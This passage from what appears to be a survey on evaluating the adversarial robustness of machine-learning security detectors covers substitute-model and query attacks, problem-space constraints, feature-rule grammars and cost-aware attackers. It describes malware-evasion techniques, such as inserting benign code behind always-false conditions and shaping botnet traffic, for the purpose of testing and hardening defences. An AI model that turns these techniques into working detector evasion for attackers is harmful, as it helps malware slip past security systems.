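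Google could end white-box access by retraining the model and keeping the new version private. To measure how much this would help, the researchers gave the attacker the public architecture, the training code and similar data, but not the production parameters. An attack built on one retrained model fooled another only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But as the attacker retrained more models to use as substitutes, attacks that fooled all of them at once became almost as effective as a direct attack on the target.

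Other ways of making the private model different had similar weaknesses. When the defender secretly changed which bytes the model read, attackers with up to 4,096 substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, protected the model only up to the number of changed bytes it had trained on. Training against 15 changed bytes also cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%. A tester who had stopped at one substitute would have greatly overestimated how much secrecy helps.

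The defence Google deployed scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the model. It uses only one round of the AES cipher because more rounds would destroy patterns the model needs. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker can train substitute models the same way, but has to use different keys. With 512 substitutes, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

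This follows Kerckhoffs's principle in that the method is public and only the key is secret. Replacing the key means training a new model, which is slower than changing a password but feasible. The 20% figure doesn't establish the other condition, that queries cannot extract the secret, because the attacker in that experiment worked on substitutes and did not probe the target. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who has the key, or who can make many queries, could still succeed. The defence therefore makes evasions harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. Its stated aim is to stop the router from being the weakest component. The study shows a large improvement but gives no comparable figure for the specialised scanners, so it doesn't show whether Google has met that aim.

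The study gives no success rates for the attacker that picks changes at random, so it doesn't show how much gradients help. For the attacker that uses gradients, trying more candidates at each step helped up to about 8,000 and made little difference after that. The researchers attribute this to the gradient having already identified the bytes that matter. Random changes to many bytes could sometimes fool even the defended model.

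### Substitutes with and without queries

*REPLICANT*, a study of Android malware by McFadden and colleagues, reports results for random choice. Its attacker trains a substitute on separate data and may submit each malware sample to the real detector up to 20 times, seeing only the label. A program practises against the substitute, learning by trial and error which harmless code fragments to insert and when to submit the result. The researchers combined seven detectors, three sets of features and two training years into 42 models, then tested every pairing of substitute and target.

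Across all 1,764 pairs, the learned attacker evaded the target with 78.8% of samples, using 7.4 queries on average. An attacker that chose fragments and submission times at random, with the same limit of 20 queries, succeeded with 59.4%. Two earlier attacks, guided by confidence scores from the substitute rather than the target, reached 61.5% and 56.6%, about the same as random choice.

McFadden and colleagues also had the learned attacker finish each sample on the substitute and submit it once, as in a classic transfer attack. This worked for 43.3% of samples, a lower success rate than random choice achieved with 20 queries. Even when the substitute and target had the same design and differed only in their training data, 59.4% of the finished samples succeeded, compared with 96.6% when the attacker could query the target. A test that relies on transfer alone would miss many evasions that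 an outsider could find with a few queries. The results also imply that a limit of 100 queries gives little protection against this attacker.

(The exact rates depend on the data. When the researchers used a stricter rule for labelling an app as malware, the 78.8% rose to 94.1%.)

The evidence on how to attack the substitute is weaker. A random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, has no gradients to follow, even for someone who knows all its parameters. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, therefore trained a neural network to imitate one and built their attacks on the network. A one-step gradient attack fooled the forest up to 52.9% of the time, and ten-step PGD only 45.2%. They conclude that PGD fits its changes too closely to the substitute.

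The paper's figures don't support the claim that PGD overfitted to the substitute. The paper gives each attack's success rate on the forest and the ratio of that rate to its success rate on the substitute. Dividing the first by the second gives about 66% on the substitute for both attacks at every budget. If PGD had overfitted, it should have done better there than the one-step attack. Carlini and colleagues regard an iterative attack that fails to beat a single-step one as a likely sign of a mistake in the attack. The success rates also include the roughly 12% of files that the forest misclassified before any attack, and the attacks changed 30 numerical features, not working programs.

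An attack can even do more damage to the target than to the model it was built on. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built attacks on a neural network that detects intrusions and transferred them to a random forest. At the smallest change they tried, the neural network kept 95.5% accuracy, while the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%. They attribute this to the forest's sharp thresholds, which a tiny change can cross. If so, the direction of the change may matter little, and the result is better evidence of the forest's brittleness than of what the two models share. They, too, changed feature values without rebuilding the traffic.

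### Does white-box robustness imply black-box robustness?

Carlini and colleagues state that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones. In the same document, they tell testers to be suspicious when a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. That result would never occur if the implication held in every experiment.

The implication is true of the best possible attacks. A tester with full access can ignore the gradients and run any attack that an outsider could. Let A*(x, b) be 1 if the best attack available at a given level of access succeeds on x within budget b, and 0 otherwise. For the same feasible set S(x),

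A*(x, b) with black-box access ≤ A*(x, b) with white-box access ≤ V(x).

If V(x) is 0, no attacker succeeds at any level of access. But a tester runs only particular attacks, and the inequality doesn't bound how far they fall short of the best one. A white-box attack that follows misleading gradients can miss an evasion that a transfer attack or a random search finds.

Even two white-box attacks can have very different success rates against the same model. McFadden and colleagues hardened a random forest by retraining it on evasions from APG, an earlier attack that greedily adds whichever code fragment lowers the detector's score most. With white-box access, APG then succeeded only 7.8% of the time, while a white-box version of REPLICANT using the same code fragments succeeded 77.4% of the time. A paper that reported only the APG result could truthfully say that the forest withstood a white-box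 attack, but readers would have no good grounds to infer that it would withstand black-box attacks.

White-box knowledge can also go out of date. In a test covering three years, McFadden and colleagues kept the attackers' learned strategies fixed while the detectors changed. Against detectors with no defence and no updates, the white-box strategy succeeded 99.9% of the time and the black-box strategy 93.9%. Against hardened detectors with monthly updates, the rates were 19.4% and 20.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The white-box attacker probably lost its advantage because it had learned under earlier conditions and could not adapt.

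*Beware the Black-Box* argues that a defence should face both white-box and black-box attacks, because a white-box attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the results input by input. If only the black-box attack succeeds on an input, the white-box attack has a fault, often gradient masking, which the tester can investigate using that input.

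The reverse result, in which white-box attacks outperform transfer attacks, is less informative. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector for images, found that transfer attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a large one, and counted this as evidence against gradient masking. A poor substitute model would produce the same pattern, so the finding needs support from the study's other checks, such as whether stronger gradient attacks do progressively more damage.

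One recent result looks like a counterexample to the implication. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows malware detector that updates itself every month as malware changes. It converts each program into an image and classifies the image. They attacked it with white-box PGD, which alters the image, and with MalGuise, a black-box attack that uses the detector's score to guide edits to the program's instructions that don't change what the program does. They then hardened the detector against each attack in turn.

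| Detector | Success of white-box PGD | Success of black-box MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% |
| Hardened against PGD | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Hardened against MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% |

The PGD column is for changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. Hardening against PGD nearly eliminated the white-box evasions but did not reduce the black-box ones. The inequality still holds, because the two attacks have different feasible sets. PGD can change every pixel slightly, and the resulting image need not correspond to a program. MalGuise can change parts of the image by any amount and enlarge the file by up to 5%, but the program has to keep working. MalGuise's images mostly lie outside the set that the PGD test searched, so robustness in one set does not imply robustness in the other. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that robustness is a property of a model and a threat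 together, not of the model alone.

For the same reason, the gap between 100% and 12.9% doesn't measure the value of white-box access. Measuring that would take two attacks allowed the same program edits, one choosing them by gradient and the other by score. The 12.9% may well understate how many evasions MalGuise's edits could produce. The same attack evaded a different detector more than 90% of the time, and Li and colleagues suspect that their detector smooths out small local changes, leaving the search with a weak signal. A tester with the detector's parameters could look for the evasions this search missed.

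## Specifying what a constrained attacker can do

Hardening Li and colleagues' Windows detector against pixel changes did not protect it against edits to the program. Before choosing a search method, an evaluator therefore has to decide which changes the attacker can make and write that decision down precisely enough for someone else to apply it.

### Why a limit on size fits security poorly

Tests on images usually cap how far the pixel values may move, as a proxy for whether a person still sees the same picture. The cap is workable for images because almost any set of pixel values is still a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this cap in well over fifty papers on defences but could not find a compelling case of a real attacker who needs a change that nobody can notice. Someone who illegally streams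 a boxing match, for example, crops the picture or films a television screen to get past copyright detection, and viewers put up with it because they want to see the fight. The cap is also a poor measure of what people notice, since moving a whole image one pixel sideways is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

For programs, a limit on the size of a change excludes some changes that real attackers can make and allows others that they cannot use. Malware that steals passwords still steals them after its author appends a million bytes to the file. But Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) warn in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* that a single misplaced byte will most likely corrupt the whole executable.

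To fix this, they replace the sum x + δ with a function h(x; δ), which makes an edit designed to keep the object working. The vector δ holds the settings of the edit, such as the angle when h rotates an image, or the bytes to write when h fills unused space in a Windows program. They still limit the size of the edit by counting the bytes inserted, deleted or replaced, but the limit now applies only to files that should run.

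Counting changed features can also make a defence look stronger than it is, as with PAD-SMA. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights so that an attacker has to change more than 50 features on average. An earlier Android attack changed at most 20 features, and Sec-SVM would look strong under that cap.

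Pierazzi and colleagues set no such cap and inserted code from harmless apps. Every app that their tool could modify without crashing evaded both detectors, and inserting the code usually took under 100 seconds per app. The extra features were easy to add because one piece of inserted code can carry many of them. Sec-SVM's apparent robustness also came with lower detection. Before any attack, it caught 4,108 of 5,952 malicious apps, while the ordinary version caught 5,330.

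A limit on the size of a change also assumes that the attacker starts from a particular original, and some attackers don't. Someone pirating a boxing match has to show that fight, but a spammer can write a new message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. Whether attackers can choose their starting point affects how to interpret a result. Suppose a detector stops every permitted variant of 95 out of 100 malicious files. It stops 95% of attackers who must use one file drawn at random, but an attacker who can use any of the 100 can evade it with a variant of one of the other five.

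### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints that the designer of a problem-space attack should define. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs and network connections, from which a detector computes the numerical vectors that make up the feature space.

Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. In one Android attack, for example, the attacker can insert code but cannot delete any. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) gives an example from network traffic, in which an attacker controls an infected computer and wants its traffic to look harmless. This attacker can open new connections and send more packets, but cannot take back traffic or edit the security monitor's logs.

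Preserved semantics covers what the changed object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests, such as whether both programs give the same output for the same input. Their Android attack places the inserted code behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. In the traffic example, the infected computer must continue its malicious activity, so Chernikova and Oprea leave its existing connections unchanged.

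*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) splits this constraint into three requirements for Windows programs. The file must keep its format, run, and remain malicious. A tester should check each separately, since a well-formed file may crash on startup and a file that runs may no longer be harmful. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* adds that the operating system must still recognise the file as the intended type, or it will not open the file for the victim.

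An object is plausible if a person inspecting it would think it was ordinary. The Android attack uses complete pieces of code from real apps and rejects any piece that would add more than one permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous. Chernikova and Oprea keep the size and duration of connections within the ranges in their training data, which also helps the added traffic blend in.

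Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives ordinary clean-up steps that involve no machine learning. Some program analysis tools strip out code that can never run, which would undo the Android attack, so its false condition is designed to be hard for such tools to recognise. For traffic, the monitoring software Zeek closes a connection that has been idle for some time, for example 30 seconds. An evasion that depends on one long, silent connection would therefore not appear in the logs as planned.

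The four constraints are still in use. McFadden and colleagues adopt them, as does *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of Android detectors facing an attacker who can only add material. *DroidBreaker* (2026), another Android attack paper, keeps the first two but does not treat plausibility and robustness to preprocessing as strict requirements. It argues that robust clean-up is harder to build than earlier papers assumed, and that no machine-learning malware detector has yet implemented the steps they proposed. It also objects that earlier work never validated plausibility empirically.

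The argument about preprocessing is sound for a test of an existing system, because f already includes any clean-up the system performs. Adding hypothetical steps would only make the test miss evasions that work today. The constraint is useful when a claim has to hold after the next update, because a defender may add a filter for unused code.

An attack needs to look plausible only if someone inspects it. Nobody does with a fully automatic scanner, whereas the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent uncertain pages to human analysts. Tests of plausibility also vary widely. For one of the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compare, the researchers surveyed developers about whether altered source code looked suspicious, so the complaint in *DroidBreaker* is too broad if it covers all software. For PDFs, the standard was that a reader could still open the file. Pierazzi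 and colleagues themselves showed that their modified apps start on an emulator and have statistics similar to those of harmless apps, but not that the apps would fool an analyst.

### The optimisation problem and side effects

Let z be the original object, φ the function that turns an object into features, and g the malware score. Let T be a sequence of edits, so that T(z) is the modified object. For a detector with two labels, Pierazzi and colleagues' problem is to

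minimise g(φ(T(z))) over all sequences T of available transformations,

subject to three conditions:

- τ(T(z)) = τ(z) for every behaviour test τ.
- π(T(z)) = 1 for every plausibility test π, where 1 means a pass.
- q(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step q.

The attacker looks for the permitted edits that give the lowest malware score. The modified object must behave like the original, look ordinary to an inspector and remain unchanged after every clean-up step. The feasible set S(z) contains all objects that meet these conditions, and a reachable evasion exists if any of them scores below the detector's threshold.

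The last condition is stricter than an attacker needs. A clean-up step might delete a comment from the modified program without breaking the evasion. An evaluator can instead require only that the cleaned object q(T(z)) still evades the detector and does its harm.

Attackers often plan a change in features first and then look for edits that produce it. Suppose the original has features x = φ(z) and the attacker wants to change them by δ. The finished object will generally have the features

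φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η contains the side-effect features. These are features that change only because a modified object has to remain valid. To insert a call to an Android function, for example, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the function depends on, and the detector may count those additions too.

Side effects can raise or lower the malware score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them exactly in advance. The same code can have different side effects in different apps. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated these effects by inserting each piece of code into a minimal app, and discarded the pieces that looked malicious overall.

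### A worked example

A toy Android detector looks for four components, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). A is the code that sends expensive text messages, which is how the malware makes money. B is a text string left over from the toolkit that built it. C is a map screen and D is a settings page, both common in harmless apps. The score is

−1 + 3A + 1.5B − 1.2C − 1.0D,

and the detector flags any app that scores above 0. The malware starts with A and B only, so it scores −1 + 3 + 1.5 = 3.5.

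An attacker who can only add components has four permitted apps. The original scores 3.5, adding D gives 2.5, adding C gives 2.3, and adding both gives 1.3. The detector flags all four, so this attacker cannot evade it.

Suppose the attacker can also delete the leftover string. Removing B and adding both C and D brings the score to −1 + 3 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the app now passes the same detector.

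Finally, suppose that the map screen cannot work without a location permission, which the detector counts as a fifth component that adds 0.5 to the score. Every app with C now scores 0.5 more. The attacker's best option is still to remove B and add C and D, but the resulting score is now 0.3. Without the map screen, the lowest possible score is 1.0, so the side effect leaves the attacker no way to evade the detector.

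| What the attacker can do | Components of the lowest-scoring app | Score | Evasion exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add C and D | A, B, C, D | 1.3 | No |
| Add C and D, remove B | A, C, D | −0.2 | Yes |
| The same, but C requires a location permission | A, C, D, location permission | 0.3 | No |

A side effect can also help the attacker. If the location permission were worth −1.5 instead of +0.5, the attacker who can only add components would reach 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2 and pass. An evaluator who ignores side effects may therefore report infeasible evasions or miss feasible ones.

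Removing A would lower the score more than any other edit. With A removed and D added, the app scores −1 + 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 and passes. But this app no longer sends the text messages, so passing it is correct. An evaluation that did not require preserved semantics would count it as an evasion.

In this detector, additions help the attacker only because C and D have negative weights. *More Is Never Less* points out that additions can also dilute the evidence when a detector averages over the strings in an app. If one suspicious string scores 1 and the attacker adds nine that score 0, the average falls to 0.1.

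### Writing the constraints as rules about features

Many detectors of fraud and network intrusion work on tables of numbers. Researchers often attack these numbers directly, since building real traffic for every attempt is slow. They then have to translate the constraints into rules about features. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, use four kinds of rule:

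- Mutability: which features the attacker can change at all.
- Boundaries: the lowest and highest value of each feature.
- Types: whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category.
- Relations: how features depend on each other.

Consider a record of outgoing traffic with 10 packets, a mean packet size of 200 bytes and a total of 2,000 bytes. The destination port is fixed because the malware's controller listens there. A packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes, so the mean cannot exceed 1,500. The number of packets must be whole. The three quantities also satisfy the relation

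total bytes = packets × mean size.

An attack that treats the features as independent might find that a record gets past the detector when the number of packets doubles from 10 to 20 while the mean stays at 200 bytes and the total at 2,000. No traffic could produce that record, because 20 packets averaging 200 bytes add up to 4,000 bytes. If the attacker sends ten extra packets of 1,000 bytes each, the total becomes 12,000 and the mean becomes 600. All three features then change, and the detector's score may move the other way. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that a realistic test must separate the features an attacker controls from those that follow from them.

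One of the log records that Chernikova and Oprea's attack added satisfies the same relation. It contains 87 packets and 112,404 bytes, or exactly 1,292 bytes per packet, which is under the 1,500 limit.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, gave such rules a formal grammar:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ≽ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

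ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. The second line defines a numerical expression ψ, which can be a constant c, a feature f, the value xᵢ that a feature had in the original input, or two expressions joined by ⊕, which stands for +, −, × or ÷. The first line defines a rule ω, which can compare two expressions, with ≽ standing for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >, or require a feature to take one of several listed values. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine rules into longer ones.

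The traffic relation is a single comparison in this grammar. An if-then rule needs an "or". For example, "if the protocol is UDP, there are no TCP flags" becomes "protocol ≠ UDP or number of TCP flags = 0". Rules can also include the original values xᵢ, so they can describe an attacker who can only add traffic. If the original traffic has 10 packets and 2,000 total bytes, the rules are packets ≥ 10 and total bytes ≥ 2,000.

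A set of correct rules can still be too loose. Suppose the attacker adds one packet to the record above, making 11. The limit on the mean allows a total of up to 11 × 1,500 = 16,500 bytes. But the original ten packets contain only 2,000 bytes and the new one can add at most 1,500, so the true maximum is 3,500. The missing rule is

total bytes − 2,000 ≤ 1,500 × (packets − 10).

Without it, an evaluator might count impossible records as evasions.

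The number of rules varies greatly between datasets. For a loan application dataset, Simonetto and colleagues identified 94 boundaries, 19 fixed features and 10 relations, including the standard formula linking the monthly instalment to the loan amount, interest rate and term. For a botnet traffic dataset, they identified 324 fixed features and 360 relations.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) uses a more compact notation, r(x) ≤ b, where r computes one number for each rule and b lists the limits. An equality becomes two inequalities, one in each direction. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the detector misclassifies the changed input and that input satisfies every rule.

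Requiring altered records to satisfy the rules as well as fool the model can change a result completely. In the 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues ran ordinary PGD against a neural network that detects botnet traffic. The attack fooled the network on all 389 malicious records, but none of the altered records satisfied the rules, so its success rate was 100% if every misclassification counted and 0% if only valid records did. A search that took the rules into account from the start then found valid evasions for all 389.

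A low success rate after filtering is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) projected the results of existing attacks on intrusion detectors onto the set of valid inputs, which reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to almost 100%. The drop shows that the original results greatly overstated what those attacks could do with real traffic, but not how well an attack designed around the rules would do. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changed traffic features without enforcing protocol rules, and so reported a weakness in the model without claiming that every altered record could occur in real traffic.

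### Pricing the changes

Some changes are possible but expensive. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector whose inputs are the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. An attacker starts with a $200 transaction sent from an Android phone. It is unclear whether switching to an iPhone is a small change or a large one, but the change can be measured by the price of an iPhone.

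They therefore replace the size limit with a budget. If c(x, x′) is what it costs the attacker to turn x into x′, the permitted inputs are the feasible ones with

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ε is now an amount of money. Costs can add up over several features, and raising a feature can cost more than lowering it. This is the price of making the change, which differs from the search cost, the effort of finding out which change works. The price helps determine which inputs belong to S(x), so it affects whether a reachable evasion exists. Search cost does not.

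A single budget for all inputs ignores what the attacker stands to gain. Evading the detector with a $2,000 transaction is worth more than evading it with $200, and justifies spending more. Kireev and colleagues therefore also define an attacker who proceeds only if

gain(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the minimum acceptable profit. If the amount stays the same and the attacker wants to make at least $50, the $200 transaction justifies spending up to $150 and the $2,000 one up to $1,950. A test with a fixed budget of $150 would miss evasions of the second transaction that are still profitable.

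In the toy Android example without the side effect, the only app that passes needs all three edits. If removing B costs $60, adding C costs $10 and adding D costs $5, evasion costs $75. That is profitable for an attacker who expects to earn $100 from the app, but not for one who expects to earn $50.

Kireev and colleagues tested this approach on about 600,000 financial transactions, where the attacker could change the type of payment card, the email domain and the device. Successful attacks made an average profit of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model. On a set of home-loan applications, training a model against a fixed budget gave little protection from profit-seeking attackers, and one setting increased their profit. Training that accounted for the attacker's gains worked better against these attackers and about as well against those with a fixed budget.

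The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If the estimated costs are too low, the test permits every change the real attacker can afford and some that they cannot. A detector that withstands the larger set also withstands the smaller one. For the same reason, the defender should err towards overestimating the attacker's gain.

But very cautious estimates of what an attacker can do can make a robust model impractical. On the transaction data, training against a large budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the three features an attacker could change worked better. Ignoring them rules out every evasion in this threat model but lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. For a detector of Twitter bots, ignoring the features that attackers can buy, such as likes and retweets, lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%.

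These results depend on the prices the researchers assigned, some of which were for hypothetical attack methods. The researchers also chose features that don't depend on each other, so an evaluator who wants to price changes to network traffic would still need the rules for how features relate.

### What the written specification must contain

Another team can test the same attacker only if the specification defines which inputs the attacker is allowed to produce. The table lists what the specification should contain, using Chernikova and Oprea's attack on a botnet detector as an example.

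| Item | Example from Chernikova and Oprea |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Traffic from an infected computer passes as benign |
| The system, and whether it can change during the test | A neural network that uses 756 features per one-minute window, trained before the attack |
| The original inputs, and who chooses them | 407 malicious records from one recording, 397 of which the network caught |
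| Whether changes apply to real objects or to features | Features, followed by a step that converts the result into connections |
| Permitted edits | New TCP or UDP connections to an address the attacker controls, with no access to the logs |
| Rules for features, including side effects | 432 features can change; packets hold at most 1,500 bytes; totals, minimums and maximums must agree |
| Behaviour to preserve, and how to check it | Existing malicious activity, which the attack leaves untouched |
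| Plausibility | Sizes and durations stay within the ranges in the training data |
| Processing before the detector | Zeek turns traffic into logs and closes idle connections |
| Limit on size, price or profit | A maximum distance between the original and changed features |
| The attacker's knowledge | Everything in the main test; only the features in a more realistic version |

Some of these items are easy to leave out. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) found that many attacks on intrusion detectors ignore the dependencies between features. It also lists whether the attacker changes raw traffic or features as one factor that determines how realistic a test is. The entry on knowledge should also state whether the attacker knows the rules. In their 2023 benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues define five levels of access to the model and its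 training data, and test each with and without knowledge of the rules. An attacker who doesn't know the rules has the same feasible set but may waste attempts on records the system rejects as invalid.

The limit on distance is the least informative entry in the example. Chernikova and Oprea's attack succeeded on 99% of records at a distance of 16, but that distance has no direct meaning for an attacker. The attack had to alter traffic on up to three ports at small distances, but only one at distances above 12, because it could change the statistics for that port more. At distances above 10, every successful attack used at most 12 new connections. A limit of 12 new connections would be clearer, since another team could apply it to a detector with entirely different features.

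Written rules can still be ambiguous, so the evaluator should also publish them as a program that takes an original and a changed input and reports whether the change is permitted. The program should include the behaviour tests and any prices. This settles which inputs the rules allow, though another team can still dispute whether the rules describe a realistic attacker.

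## Checking that a feasible input can be built in the real world

A program that checks feature vectors against written rules can accept one that no attacker could turn into a working file or network connection, and it can reject one that an attacker could build. An evaluator who searches among feature vectors therefore has to show that the result holds for real objects, or build the objects and test them.

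### From features back to objects

Computing features from an object is easy. For example, software can list an app's permissions and text strings in seconds. The inverse mapping problem is to produce an object that has the features an attacker has chosen.

A feature vector may correspond to no real object or to many. No real traffic could produce a record with 20 packets that average 200 bytes but total only 2,000. The Android detector DREBIN, on the other hand, records only whether a component is present, so an app that contains a web address once gets the same vector as an app that contains it fifty times. Some of the objects that share a vector may be useless to the attacker. If the vector shows that an app contains code for sending text messages, you can't tell from the vector whether that code runs every hour or never, so you can't tell whether the malware still works.

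Turning a change in features back into a real input is mostly not a problem for images. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a tester can follow the gradient back through the feature computation to the pixels, because each step is differentiable. This does not work for programs, because a tester cannot, for example, add 0.3 of a permission. A tester attacking a program can either edit it and check how the score changes, or use the gradient to choose features and then look for edits that come close to producing them.

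### When a feature-space evasion implies a real one

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems relating the two kinds of evasion. Let z be the original object and x its features. Let Ω be the set of feature rules that follow from the constraints on real objects, and let g be the malware score, where an object scoring below zero is classified as benign.

One theorem shows that a permitted sequence of edits T can produce an object that passes the detector only if some change in features δ satisfies Ω and has g(x + δ) < 0. The full difference between x and the features of the successful object T(z), including side effects, is such a δ. T(z) meets every constraint on real objects, so δ satisfies Ω, whose rules follow from those constraints. The detector's score depends only on the features, so x + δ gets the same passing score as T(z).

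The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that some δ satisfying Ω has g(x + δ) < 0, and that for every δ satisfying Ω there is a permitted sequence of edits with

φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

Then a real evasion exists, because the second assumption covers the particular δ that passes. The published proof builds the object one feature at a time, using edits that change a single feature by any amount without changing the others. An attacker can edit pixels this way, but in network traffic it is impossible to change the number of packets while keeping both the mean packet size and the total size fixed.

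The sufficient condition is stronger than needed to show that a feasible input exists, since one buildable δ that passes would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require every δ that passes to be buildable because an attacker may not know which edits produce the δ they want. A detector that doesn't meet the condition may therefore still be easy to evade.

Both theorems assume that Ω follows from the constraints on objects, but in practice a tester writes the rules and can get them wrong. Suppose that in the toy Android detector from the previous section, the map screen needs a location permission and the tester forgets that rule. The search finds an app that scores −0.2 and passes, but the real app would score 0.3, so the result is a false alarm. Suppose instead that the map screen needs no permission, but the tester wrongly assumes that the attacker cannot delete the leftover string. The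 lowest score under the tester's rules is 1.3, so the detector looks safe, although the attacker can build an app that scores −0.2.

| Rules about features | If a search finds an evasion | If a proof shows that there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose: they permit every real object and some impossible ones | It may be a false alarm | No real evasion exists either |
| Too tight: they permit only buildable objects but leave some out | A real evasion exists | A real evasion may lie outside the rules |

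A tester who wants to demonstrate an evasion should err towards tight feasibility rules, and one who wants to prove safety should err towards loose ones. Rules that are too loose in some places and too tight in others support neither conclusion.

### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues had to build the apps for their Android attack because side effects meant the sufficient condition could not guarantee success. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware, and trained DREBIN and its hardened version, Sec-SVM, on two thirds of the data. They split the apps at random rather than by date so that the attack could not benefit from changes in malware since training.

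The researchers started with the 500 features that count most strongly towards a harmless verdict. For each feature, they searched real apps for five pieces of code that carried it. To attack a malicious app, their program ranked the pieces by how much each would lower that app's score, including side effects, and selected them in order until the predicted score was low enough. It then inserted all the selected pieces at once and ran the detector on the finished app.

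One version of the attack stopped as soon as the app would be classified as harmless. The software finished 89.5% of the apps for DREBIN and 80.4% for Sec-SVM. The other version continued until the score was well inside the range of harmless apps, and the software finished 85% and 73.3%, respectively. The paper's 100% success rate counts only finished apps. If unfinished apps count as failures, the success rates are the same as these four completion rates.

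The researchers blame the unfinished apps on bugs in the program-analysis software they used. Such a crash is not evidence that no evasion exists for an app. But the software crashed more often when the attack had to add more features, so the finished apps may have been the easier ones. No insertion took longer than about 33 minutes.

Several checks support the claim that the apps still worked. In 100 million trials, the conditions that guard the inserted code were never true. The researchers confirmed that a standard code optimiser had not removed the insertions. Starting the apps on an emulator did not run every path through their code, so the claim that the malicious behaviour survived depends mainly on the design of the attack.

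### Training on inputs that nobody could build

Feature vectors are much faster to produce than real objects, so they are also appealing for adversarial training. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether unrealistic inputs are good enough for this. A realistic attack on Windows malware took 45 seconds per file, while PGD on the features took 0.002 seconds.

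The study hardened some models with unrealistic adversarial inputs and others with realistic ones, then tested all of them against realistic attacks. For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words and the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. The table gives robust accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic inputs | Hardened on realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
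| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris botnet) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Hardening models on unrealistic inputs gave partial protection for text, complete protection for botnet traffic and almost none for malware. For malware, producing 6,000 of these inputs instead of 1,500 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues also hardened the malware detector on vectors that all satisfied a set of written rules about Windows files, but its robust accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below the figure with no hardening.

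Their explanation is that easily generated inputs help when they move the features in the same direction as real attacks and about as far. On the botnet data, both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The average similarity in direction was 0.88 for the botnet data and 0.39 for malware, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The real malware attack also moved the features much further. The explanation fits the results, but three domains are too few to establish a general rule.

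The 100% for botnets shows only that one gradient-based attack stopped working, and another might still succeed. The "realistic" attack in that test was Chernikova and Oprea's constrained attack on features, and nobody sent the traffic. In the malware test, the same attack produced both the training and test files, so the 95.2% may not hold for other kinds of edit. The text results are more encouraging on this point, because training against one synonym attack also helped against another.

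### Rules learned from data

Writing hundreds of rules by hand requires an expert in each domain. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) instead learned the rules from data. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes those that at least one real record breaks.

Suppose the data contain four kinds of connection: remote login (SSH) over TCP, name lookup (DNS) over TCP, DNS over UDP, and clock setting (NTP) over UDP. Two rules survive:

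- The connection uses TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
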